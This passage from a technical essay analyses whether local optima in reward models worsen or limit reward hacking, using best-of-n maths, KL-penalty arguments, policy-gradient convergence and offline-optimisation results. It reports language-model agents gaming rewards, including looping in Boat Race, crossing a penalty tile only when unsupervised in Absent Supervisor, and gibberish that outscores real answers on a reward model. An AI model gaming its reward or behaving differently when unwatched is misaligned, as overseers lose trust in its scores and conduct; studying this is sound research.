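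A more serious limitation for reward models is that all these networks still had their initial random weights. The authors followed earlier work in using them and argue that random functions make the results more representative. But a reward model's weights are fitted to human comparisons, and the fitted surface could have more or fewer local optima than a random one.

There is a little evidence from a trained network. Tong, Cai and Serra ran their walk, which is a local search, and Gurobi, a global solver, for an hour each on 50 images, using a digit classifier with two layers of 500 neurons. Gurobi's result was at least 1% better for 30% of the images, so the walk certainly missed the maximum for those images, even though it could restart many times. The walk's result was at least 1% better for 68%, because a global solver that runs out of time has only the best point it has found so far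 and a loose upper bound on the maximum.

Local search over a reward model's inputs would therefore probably miss the highest reward. This does not establish harm, for two reasons. First, policy training can cross some dips that would stop a search over inputs. Second, none of these experiments has a gold reward to measure harm against. A higher output from a random network is neither better nor worse for anyone, and when a reward model is faulty, a shortfall in its reward is certain to hurt only if it exceeds twice the model's largest error.

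### Standing still and sailing in circles

Researchers have seen reinforcement learning agents settle for poor behaviour when better behaviour would have earned more reward. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained simulated bodies to walk by making random changes to a policy's weights and moving towards the changes that raised its reward. One body, Humanoid, earned 5 points for every time step in which it did not fall. Standing still for 1,000 steps therefore earned almost 5,000 points, while the best policies they found moved about and earned over 11,500. Early attempts at walking tended to end in a fall, which forfeited the bonus. The search often produced policies that stood still, which they call likely local optima. Even after they removed the bonus during training, some random seeds led to a Humanoid that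 hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

Standing still earns less of the written reward than walking and is also worse for anyone who wanted a walking robot, as the view predicts. The best case for the view with language models comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which adapts a set of small grid-based games from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The agent receives an observed reward, which serves as the proxy. The experimenter also records a hidden reward for what the designer wanted, which serves as the gold reward. In some games the two rewards are the same.

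Çağatan and Zhao presented each grid as text and asked the model to reason and then choose a move: up, down, left or right. The prompt did not explain the objective or the rewards. They trained four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four episodes and at most 50 moves per episode. Before training, all four did very badly. Training then succeeded at every size in a game where the agent must get past lava that moves between training and testing. Three other games went less well:

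- In Boat Race, the agent should sail clockwise around a ring, and it earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, observed reward levelled off at about 22, and hidden reward ended near 0.
- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to use the shortcut. The 14-billion model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Two of three runs with the 7-billion model reached about 25 and 10.
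- In Island Navigation, the agent must walk to a goal without entering the water. The smaller models took water for the goal and learned to walk into it.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute these outcomes to the models' initial competence. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it finds a rewarding routine almost at once. GRPO reinforces that routine because it scores higher than the other, more erratic attempts in the group, and the model soon stops trying anything else.

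They tried several ways of preventing this lock-in. Comparing individual moves made from the same position, instead of whole episodes, led to the same policies in the two games where they tested it. A prompt that encouraged the model to explore delayed the unsafe shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Showing the model its last ten moves instead of its last two did not help either. A small bonus for randomness changed nothing in the games that had gone wrong, and a bonus ten times larger made the model's output incoherent. Random variation in the next token is a poor way of finding a different route, which requires many unusual moves in a row.

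They also tested larger models without training them on the games, and the results seem to support the view even more strongly. In Boat Race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells and averaged 9.43 on observed reward and 12.66 on hidden reward. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed laps of the course and averaged 24.07 and 48.42. The model that exploited the reward did worse on both measures, so it looks as if a better optimiser would have sailed the course instead.

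### Did the locked-in policies fall short?

A locked-in policy supports the view only if some other policy would have earned more observed reward. If the policy already earns nearly all the observed reward available, the problem lies in the reward, and a better optimiser would change little. The rules of Boat Race are simple enough to check this by hand.

Leike and colleagues give the agent +3 for entering an arrow tile clockwise and −1 for every move. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) shows the board as a ring of eight cells with an arrow on every second cell. A full clockwise lap takes eight moves and enters four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per move. In the loop, the agent enters an arrow on one move and backs off it on the next, which earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, also half a point per move. The agent starts next to an arrow,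 so with either strategy it enters an arrow 25 times in 50 moves and earns 75 − 50 = 25 points.

The loop and the laps earn exactly the same observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao list the maximum observed reward as roughly 50, but they took that estimate from the original paper, where episodes last 100 moves. Their own episodes last 50 moves, so the maximum is 25, and the trained models came close with 22. A perfect optimiser could have gained the other three points by making the loop cleaner, and the observed reward would have given it no incentive to switch to laps.

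The tie also changes how to interpret the comparison between the two untrained models. Looping for the whole episode would earn 25 observed points and almost no hidden ones, because a loop makes no net progress. GPT-5-mini instead averaged 9.43 and 12.66, which suggests that it made some progress round the ring but wasted many moves. In the episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, the loop began only after move 36. GPT-5-mini scored below Qwen3-235B-Thinking on observed reward because it played inefficiently, not because loops earn less than laps. Neither model had trained on the game, so neither result shows where an optimiser stops.

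More exploration would probably not have helped in Boat Race. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on the game from scratch, without a language model's initial competence. One, Rainbow, began with entirely random moves and became less random over 900,000 steps. Both learned to go back and forth instead of completing the course.

At least in a small network, the loop in Boat Race also seems to lie in the same connected region of roughly equal observed reward as the laps, and not on a separate peak that traps a policy. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained ten small networks on the game's hidden reward, so that all ten sailed laps. They then changed each network's weights gradually, steering towards different behaviour while trying to keep the observed reward constant, and three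 of the ten ended in the loop.

The other two games support the view better. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward adds 50 for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for each move. It also subtracts 30 for crossing the penalty tile, but only when the supervisor is present, which is in half the episodes. The hidden reward subtracts the 30 whether or not the supervisor is present, so the difference between the two rewards shows how often the agent crosses the tile unsupervised. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, the difference was about 15, which means the agent crossed the tile in almost every unsupervised episode.

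The two model sizes seem to behave differently under supervision. The 14-billion-parameter model earned an observed reward of 40, and Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum at about 40. It must therefore have incurred almost no penalties, which means it usually took the long way when the supervisor was present, the best policy for the observed reward. The 7-billion-parameter model's 25 points are consistent with a policy that always takes the shortcut and incurs the penalty half the time, giving up about 15 points of observed reward.

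We can use these figures to roughly separate the two sources of loss. The best hidden reward is also about 40. The policy that maximises observed reward has a hidden reward of about 25, so the mismatch loss is about 15. The 7-billion model stopped at a hidden reward of 10, so its solver effect is also about 15. Better optimisation would have made this agent safer, because the agent would at least have avoided the tile when someone was watching. The 14-billion model has a mismatch loss of the same size and almost no solver effect. These figures are approximate and come from a few runs, and the 14-billion runs in this game stopped before they had fully converged.

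In Island Navigation, the observed and hidden rewards are identical, so any loss must come from the solver rather than from a mismatch between them. The best score is about 46, which GPT-5-mini reached without training. The four Qwen2.5 models scored between −2 and −8 before training, and training improved the smaller ones only slightly. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, but others did not.

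The trap in this game resembles the one in the example of South Africa's president, where a policy that begins "Cyril" does worse unless it usually continues with "Ramaphosa". Suppose walking into the water takes three moves and costs 3 points. Suppose that an agent that sets off across the island instead reaches the goal with probability q, for 45 points, and otherwise wanders for all 50 moves, for −50. Setting off is the better choice only if

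45q − 50(1 − q) > −3,

which means that q must be above about one half. An agent that is worse than this at finding its way gains by drowning more often, and then it gets less practice at finding its way.

| Game and trained model | Observed reward | Best observed reward | Hidden reward | Best hidden reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | about 22 | 25 | near 0 | 50 |
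| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 40 | about 10 | about 40 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | about 40 | about 40 | about 25 | about 40 |
| Island Navigation, smaller models | slightly above −8 to −2 | about 46 | same as observed | about 46 |

### From written rewards to learned ones

Local optima, or something that behaves like them, can clearly make an agent perform much worse. But the clearest loss occurs where the reward is exactly right, and an agent that drowns itself under a correct reward has failed to learn rather than over-optimised. In the other two games, hidden reward didn't end lower than it began either. The 7-billion-parameter model's hidden reward started at −23 in Boat Race and −56 in Absent Supervisor, and training raised it in both, though by less than it raised the observed reward.

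The view could still explain a falling gold reward. A policy might get worse as it climbs towards a nearby exploit, while a stronger optimiser would have reached a distant response that scores higher and is also better. This requires the reward model to give its highest scores to good responses, even though some of its lower peaks are exploits.

The gridworld rewards meet this condition unusually well because people wrote them by hand. Each is a short formula that is correct, or wrong in one identifiable way, and the policy that maximises it in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation is fairly good. A learned reward model can be wrong about any response, and the responses it overrates are concentrated among its top scores. The case for added harm is therefore strongest for proxies that are nearly right, such as an automatic check of a mathematical answer, and weakest for a reward model that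 a policy can badly over-optimise, because that model's maximum may itself be the worst exploit.

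## The view that stopping at a local optimum limits the harm

If a reward model gives its highest scores to its worst exploits, a training run that stops at a nearby local optimum earns less proxy reward but avoids the responses on which the reward model is most wrong. The solver effect is then negative, as in case two of the nine-response example.

The argument starts from the fact that the candidate with the highest score on an imperfect measure tends to be overrated, and more so when the search is wider. But that candidate may still be better than the one a narrower search would have found. So the argument also requires a reason for gold reward to fall as the search gets stronger, and it depends on local optima stopping the search in time.

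### Why the top score is an overestimate

Suppose that a response's proxy reward U is its gold reward V plus an error X, that V and X are independent, and that both average zero. A response can reach the top because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both are true. If V and X are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward u is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

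When V and X have equal variances, half of any lead in proxy reward is, on average, a lead in gold reward. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses has an expected proxy reward of 2.5 and an expected gold reward of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, these rise to 4.6 and 2.3, so the overestimate and the gold reward both nearly double.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this overestimate the selection tax. They prove that if the errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the winner among N candidates is overrated by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. They also give cases with independent normal errors in which the tax is at least 0.63σ times the normal quantile at 1 − 1/N. With σ = 1, this lower bound is 1.95 for 1,000 candidates and 3.0 for a million, so the tax grows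 slowly with N.

A surrogate's average accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the candidate it selects. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate can have an R² (the usual measure of fit) arbitrarily close to 1 and still select the worst candidate, because one badly overrated candidate among very many hardly affects the fit.

In the normal case, a stronger search always raises expected gold reward, and the only harm is that the developer misjudges how good the winner is. So nothing so far is a reason to prefer a weak search.

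### When more selection stops helping

Rare, large errors change the picture. Suppose gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right except that it overrates one response in 10,000 by 10 points, whatever the response's quality. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| n | Proxy reward of the winner | Gold reward of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
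| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 13.2 | 3.2 |

Up to about 1,000 draws, the pool usually contains no overrated response, and selection works well. At 30,000 draws, it nearly always contains a few, and selection picks one of them, which is typically mediocre. Stopping at 1,000 draws therefore gives a gold reward 2 points higher than continuing to 30,000, as the view predicts. With ten million draws, the pool contains about a thousand overrated responses, and selection picks the best of those, so gold reward recovers. A weaker search is therefore safer only over part of the range.

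The recovery depends on all the large errors being the same size. If still rarer responses had still larger errors, further optimisation would eventually favour those responses instead. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study responses whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold, assuming that error and gold reward are independent. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and gold reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected gold reward eventually returns to its ordinary average, because very high scores are almost always due to one very large error, which is unrelated to quality. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and gold reward has no upper limit, expected gold reward grows without limit.

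Limiting KL divergence from the reference policy does not prevent the heavy-tailed failure. Suppose the reference policy produces some response once in a million draws and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that produces it 1% of the time gains 10 points of average proxy reward with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, and the other 99% of its responses are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves arbitrarily high average proxy reward within any KL limit above zero.

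Kwa and colleagues then checked the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from the chat model would be about 13 nats. This suggests light tails, although the test measured scores and not errors, and Kwa and colleagues caution that a stronger search might find more high-scoring sequences.

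Gao and colleagues measured gold reward falling, although it would have kept rising if the errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because error and gold reward are not independent. They describe a reward model that is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of gold reward, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to ordinary responses. The average gold reward of the selected responses therefore stays below 1 however strict the selection is.

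Gold reward can end up lower than it began only if errors depend on quality strongly enough that the responses with the largest positive errors are worse than average. Many known exploits fit this description, such as padding or flattery that raises the score and makes the answer worse. The argument that stopping at a local optimum limits the harm is therefore strong for reward models with errors of this kind and weak for those whose errors are merely noisy.

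### The geometry of stopping early

Gold reward can also rise and then fall without any random error. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides and no dents. Training approximately follows the path of steepest ascent, which runs straight in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest until it hits a side of the polytope, then continues along that side.

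If the directions of proxy and gold reward differ by less than 90 degrees, gold reward rises until the path hits a side. The path then has to turn, and the new direction may lower gold reward while still raising proxy reward.

With one prompt and three possible responses, the frequencies are just the probabilities of the responses, and the polytope is a triangle. Take these rewards:

| Response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
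| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | −2 |

A policy that gives responses A, B and C equally often earns a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 1. Steepest ascent first moves all of C's probability to A, so the policy gives A two thirds of the time and B one third, for a proxy reward of 3.33 and a gold reward of 2.33. After that, only moving probability from B to A raises the proxy reward. The path ends when the policy always gives A, for a proxy reward of 4 and a gold reward of 2.

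Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping at the right turn. The developer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards, measured after discarding any part of a reward that doesn't affect how it ranks policies. At each turn, one divides the proxy reward to be gained on the next stretch by the length of that stretch, and stops if the result is below

sin θ × (length of the proxy reward's direction).

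In the example, the proxy's direction has length 2.83 and the angle is 41 degrees, so the threshold is 1.85. The policy gains 2.83 in proxy reward per unit of distance on the first stretch, which is above the threshold, but 1.41 on the second, which is below it. The rule therefore stops the policy at the turn, where gold reward is highest.

A step whose gain per unit of distance is at or above the threshold provably cannot lower any gold reward within the angle θ, while a step below the threshold would lower at least one of them. Gains per unit of distance shrink along a path of steepest ascent, so the stopping rule picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case gold reward.

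This caution can reduce the reward a developer gets. Suppose A were really worth 3 and B worth 2. The angle would be only 19 degrees, but a developer who knew only that it was at most 41 degrees would stop at the same turn and get 2.67 instead of 3. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in gridworlds and other small simulated environments with randomly chosen rewards. Gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

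The result supports weak optimisation, but not relying on local optima. A linear function on a convex polytope has no local maximum below its global one, so all the protection here comes from stopping partway up. A local optimum would often stop the run too late. As a run climbs smoothly towards one, its rate of gain falls to zero, so the rate drops below any positive threshold before the run gets there. By the time the run reaches the optimum, the policy may already have traded B for A. At most, the local optimum keeps the run from going on to something worse.

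### Climbing a surrogate from the data

Engineers who optimise designs with a surrogate can test whether local search avoids the surrogate's errors, because they can score the chosen designs afterwards. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies problems where one has to propose better designs using only a fixed set of past designs and their measured values. The obvious approach is to fit a network to the data and run gradient ascent on the design. For the body of a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the best design in the dataset had a normalised value of 0.565. The best of the 128 designs produced by plain gradient ascent averaged 0.293 over eight trials. So local search alone can find harmful errors.

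Conservative objective models use gradient ascent to find such errors during training and remove them:

1. Take a design x₀ with measured value y from the dataset. Run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network f̂, starting from x₀, and call the result x_T.
2. Adjust the network's weights to reduce (f̂(x₀) − y)² + α[f̂(x_T) − f̂(x₀)]. The first term fits the data. The second lowers the score of the design that ascent found and raises the score of the real one.
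3. Repeat. Adjust α so that the average score of the designs found by ascent exceeds the average score of real designs by no more than a fixed margin.
4. When training ends, start from the best design in the dataset, run 50 steps of ascent, and return the result.

If α is large enough and some smoothness assumptions hold, the surrogate does not, on average, overestimate the designs that ascent reaches. The guarantee covers only those designs, so the final search takes the same number of steps as the searches during training. The method depends on a limited optimiser, but the engineer sets the limit and trains the surrogate to match it.

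On seven tasks from Design-Bench, a public benchmark, the conservative model averaged a normalised score of 0.985. The next best method, ascent on the average of several networks, scored 0.852, and plain ascent scored 0.750. Trabucco and colleagues count the conservative model among the best on four of the seven tasks. On a task that involves designing DNA sequences of eight letters, however, plain ascent scored higher, with 0.977 against the conservative model's 0.945.

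The method is now a standard baseline. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) compares against it and several successors, including one that trains the surrogate to match the direction of improvement in the data and one that uses a generative model to pull proposals back towards the data. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a call to train surrogates to rank designs instead of predicting their values. Ranking matters because, according to Ma and Zhao, a surrogate's choice is within ε of the best in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never misorders two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. But policies still exploit reward models, which already learn from comparisons, so training on rankings does not guarantee correct rankings far from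 the data. As of October 2026, *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) still describes methods that optimise a surrogate directly as "limited by surrogate extrapolation".

Some of the newest methods learn from whole sequences of improving designs. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. The paper's theory is more relevant to local optima. It builds on earlier proofs that a function can be easy to learn on average and easy to optimise once known, but impossible to optimise from samples. One proof shows that, for convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm using a reasonable number of samples can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum. Convex functions have no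 bad local minima, so the difficulty comes entirely from missing information about the region around the optimum.

Qian and colleagues then prove that a surrogate need only be accurate at the points the optimiser visits. For gradient descent on a convex function, let ζ be the largest error in the surrogate's gradient at any visited point, D the width of the search region, G the steepest true slope, and T the number of steps. The average of the visited points is then worse than the true minimum by at most

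(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD.

Errors elsewhere do not affect the bound, however large they are. This is good theoretical support for the idea that a search with limited reach can tolerate a worse reward model. But the surrogate has to be accurate everywhere the search goes, including where it stops, and it is not accurate at a local optimum that is itself an exploit.

### Validity domains

Engineers who use global solvers cannot rely on the solver getting stuck at a local optimum, so they restrict where it can search. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) explains that a network may be unreliable when it extrapolates far from its training data, so it is prudent to add constraints that keep its inputs close to that data. The allowed region is called a validity domain. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) adds that optimal solutions often lie at the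 extremes of the permitted region, where the model is least trustworthy.

A common choice of domain is the convex hull of the data, which contains every weighted average of the training points. If the data fall into separate clusters, the hull includes the empty space between them, which can be avoided by using a separate hull for each cluster. Another choice is an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. Points that take very few splits to isolate are outliers, and *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (2022) turns this test into constraints that a solver can handle. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) cites a comparison of six kinds of domain in which the isolation forest was generally the most accurate.

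The tiny network used earlier, with a local peak at x = 1 and a higher one at x = 3, shows how limiting the domain differs from stopping at a local optimum. Suppose all the training data lay between 0 and 1.5, and the peak at 3 is an artefact of extrapolation. Gradient ascent from x = 0.5 stops at 1 and avoids the artefact, but ascent from x = 2.5 reaches it. If the engineer limits x to the range of the data, every solver avoids the artefact wherever it starts, and even a global solver returns x = 1.

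A KL budget plays a similar role in RLHF, but it is a looser limit because the policy can still produce a very unusual response if it does so rarely.

### Checking proposals against the true objective

Another safeguard is to use the surrogate only to propose candidates, and to check them against the true objective before accepting them. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, studied derivative-free optimisation, in which evaluating the true objective takes resources and the solver can't obtain its gradient directly. Their basic solver estimates the gradient by changing one input at a time and measuring the change in the objective. They trained a network on the points the solver had already visited and used it in two ways. In the first, the network proposed extra candidates, and the solver kept a candidate only if it improved the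 true objective enough. In the second, the network's gradient replaced the solver's estimate. The network, its training and the basic solver were the same in both.

The basic solver alone solved 67 of 117 test problems to high accuracy. With checked proposals from the network it solved 84 to high accuracy, and with the replaced gradient it solved 65. The drop of two is small, but the network improved the results only when its proposals were checked. Bian and Xie attribute this to the check, which prevents errors in the network from causing errors in the search.

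They also attached the network to a stronger solver, which solved 88 problems alone and 86 with the network. An established software package solved 103 without any network. The stronger solvers did better here, as expected when every step is checked against the true objective. A weak search has a safety advantage only if nothing checks the score it is maximising. Standard RLHF is closer to this unchecked case, because the reward model supplies the training signal and people do not approve each update.

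When people check a reward model, they need to look at the responses the optimiser selects. In the made-up case where the reward model overrates one response in 10,000, a sample of 100 random responses has a 1% chance of including an overrated one, but the highest-scoring of 30,000 is overrated 95% of the time. Suppose we want to show that the highest-scoring of N candidates is badly overrated at most a fraction ρ of the time. Ma and Zhao prove that doing this with random checks takes a number of evaluations proportional to N/ρ. Checking the highest-scoring responses directly removes the factor N.

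### Gibberish that outscores good answers

A reward model's peaks can be far higher than the scores of ordinary answers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for high-scoring text outside natural language. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The gibberish they found scored +43.78 on average, compared with +17.48 for answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 to the same prompts and −3.42 for random tokens. Each of the 800 gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

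The true maximum of this reward model is therefore at least as high as the gibberish's score, and a perfect optimiser with no other constraint would have no reason to prefer a readable answer scoring 17. GPT-5 was not being trained against this reward model, so readable text could score above its average, but the gap is wide. Random tokens score low, so a policy would not raise its reward simply by becoming less coherent. This looks like the best evidence that local optima offer protection, because good text sits on one peak, worthless text sits on a much higher one, and most of the nonsense in between scores low.

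But Zhang and colleagues also found the gibberish by gradient-based policy training on the reward model's scores, without a KL penalty. They had no global solver and no guarantee of finding the optimum. Unlike ordinary training, their search began outside natural language. The same kind of optimiser reached the higher peak from a different start, so ordinary training's protection comes from its starting point. A developer who changed the starting policy could lose that protection without making the optimiser any stronger.

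The result also does not show that a local optimum separates ordinary answers from gibberish. A policy may fail to move towards gibberish simply because it never samples any.

With a KL penalty, a perfect optimiser might avoid the gibberish too. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by search had a log-probability of about −1,340 under their chat model. If the reference policy's total probability of writing high-scoring gibberish were that small, a 26-point lead in score would offset it only if β were below about 0.02. For larger β, the tilted policy would write almost no gibberish, so missing it in training would make almost no difference, and the solver effect from the gibberish would be close to zero. Local optima could therefore protect a run from the gibberish only if the penalty were very weak or absent and the policy would otherwise have found it.

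## The view that policy training stalls for reasons other than local optima

A third view is that policy training doesn't get stuck on local peaks in the reward model, because a policy gives some probability to every response, and training can move probability from one response to another without passing through the ones in between. The first two views treat training like a numerical solver, which moves a single candidate across the reward model's surface and stops at the first peak it reaches. On the third view, if training ends below the reward model's highest score, the likely reasons are that the policy almost never produces the better responses, or that the reward model gives nearly the same score to the responses it does produce.

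The difference matters in practice because a run on a plateau is still progressing, only slowly, so longer training may lead to good or bad behaviour that the policy has not yet reached. Longer training does not move a run out of a local optimum.

### Bumps disappear in the space of probabilities

For a single prompt, the policy is a list of probabilities π(y), one for each possible response. The expected proxy reward is the sum of π(y) r(y). This sum is linear in the probabilities because the scores r(y) don't change during training. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves the same for the choice of a single token.

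The average reward is a linear function of the policy's probabilities, so it has no local optima below the global one. If any response scores above the policy's current average, moving a little probability to it from the rest raises the average, whatever its neighbours score. In the example of nine responses in a row, the hill-climber stopped at position 2, which scores 5. A policy that always gives position 2 can move 1% of its probability straight to position 6, which scores 9, and its average rises from 5 to 5.04 despite the dip at positions 3 and 4.

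The KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so the tilted policy is its only local optimum as well as its global one. The penalty adds a term −β π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for each response y, and the second derivative of this term with respect to π(y) is −β/π(y), which is always negative.

### The same objective in the policy's weights

Developers can't adjust these probabilities directly, because nobody can list the responses. They adjust a network's weights, and the network's last step, the softmax, turns its outputs into probabilities:

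π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ_z exp(θ_z).

The numbers θ_y are the logits. The easiest policy to analyse is a tabular one, which has a separate logit for every response. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that even then, expected reward isn't always concave in the logits. With two responses that score 5 and 9, expected reward is 5 + 4σ(d), where d is the higher-scoring response's logit minus the other's and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. The curve rises from 5 to 9, but it bends upwards in its lower half and is nearly flat at both ends.

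A surface that isn't concave could have local optima, but this one has none. The slope of expected reward along one logit is

π(y) (r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's current average. A softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so for the top-scoring response this slope is positive whenever the average is below the top score. There is no stationary point at which to get stuck. With a KL penalty, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) takes the place of r(y), and the gradient vanishes only where this quantity is equal for all responses, which is at the tilted policy.

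*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) restates a more general theorem, proved by Agarwal and colleagues, about sequences of decisions. The theorem applies to a policy with a separate logit for every action in every state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k of its value. If the gradients are exact and the learning rate is constant and no higher than (1 − γ)³/8, the policy's value in every state tends to the best achievable value as the number of gradient steps goes to infinity.

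Mei and colleagues add the condition that training must have some chance of starting from each state. A language model always starts from the prompt and reaches later states only by writing partial responses. The theorem therefore covers language model training only if a whole response counts as one action.

In the example of South Africa's president, a policy that always answers "Jacob Zuma" is at a local optimum if it would usually continue "Cyril" with "Zuma". But a softmax policy can only approach that point, because it always gives "Cyril" some probability. Suppose it starts with "Cyril" 1% of the time and then continues with "Ramaphosa" 30% of the time. Under the exact gradient, the probability of "Cyril" first falls to about 0.4%, while the rare answers that start with "Cyril" raise the probability of "Ramaphosa" after it. Once the probability of "Ramaphosa" passes 60%, the probability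 of "Cyril" rises again, and the policy still reaches the right answer, only later than it would have without the local optimum.

### How long convergence can take

A guarantee about infinitely many steps may be of little practical use. For a single prompt, Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best response during training. If the policy starts with K equally likely responses, the bound is 5K²/t. With a million responses, this bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 only after 500 trillion steps.

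These are upper bounds, and training could be much faster. But Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task on which it really is that slow, or slower. To bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, softmax policy gradient needs at least

(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps, where |S| is the number of states, η is the learning rate, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead still matter, and it sits in an exponent of an exponent.

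Training is slow even though the policy begins by choosing all actions equally often, training starts from all states equally often, the gradients are exact, and no state has more than three actions. The task is a chain of key states, and each one takes at least about t^1.5 steps to settle, where t is the number of steps taken by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if an early state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

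This chain shows that a run can be stuck forever in practice, even on a surface where the theorem guarantees that it will reach the top. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard, so it doesn't indicate how long a language model would take to train.

### The nine responses with a rare top score

The nine-response example needs only one change to show the same thing. Suppose the reference policy gives position 6 with probability one in a million and position 2 otherwise. Write p for the probability of position 6. From the slope formula, the logit of position 6 rises at the rate 4p(1 − p) and the logit of position 2 falls at the same rate, so the gap between them grows at 8p(1 − p). A change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

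dp/dt = 8p²(1 − p)².

Integrating from p = 10⁻⁶ to p = 1/2 gives a time of about 1/(8 × 10⁻⁶), or 125,000 units, which is about 125,000/η steps at learning rate η.

The probability takes half of this time to rise from one in a million to two in a million. After 99% of the time, it is only one in 10,000, and the average score has risen from 5.000004 to 5.0004. The average then climbs to 7 in the last 1%. Anyone watching the average score before then would conclude that the run was stuck.

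The delay comes from the factor π(y) in the slope, which slows training on a rare response however high its reward. Natural policy gradient corrects for how strongly each weight affects the probabilities, and for a tabular policy this correction cancels the factor. Cen and Chi give the resulting update, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(step size × reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The log-odds of position 6 then rise by 4 per unit of time, so they go from −13.8 to 0 in about 3.5 units. The table also gives the time for steepest ascent on the probabilities themselves.

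| Method | Time to move half the probability, starting from one in a million | Starting from one in a trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steepest ascent on the probabilities | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Natural policy gradient | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Softmax policy gradient | 125,000 | 125 billion |

The unit of time differs slightly between methods, so the times are best compared across the columns. The scores and the dip between the peaks are the same throughout. Smoothing the reward model until the dip disappeared would not save any time, but raising the starting probability of position 6 to 1% would cut the 125,000 units to about 14.

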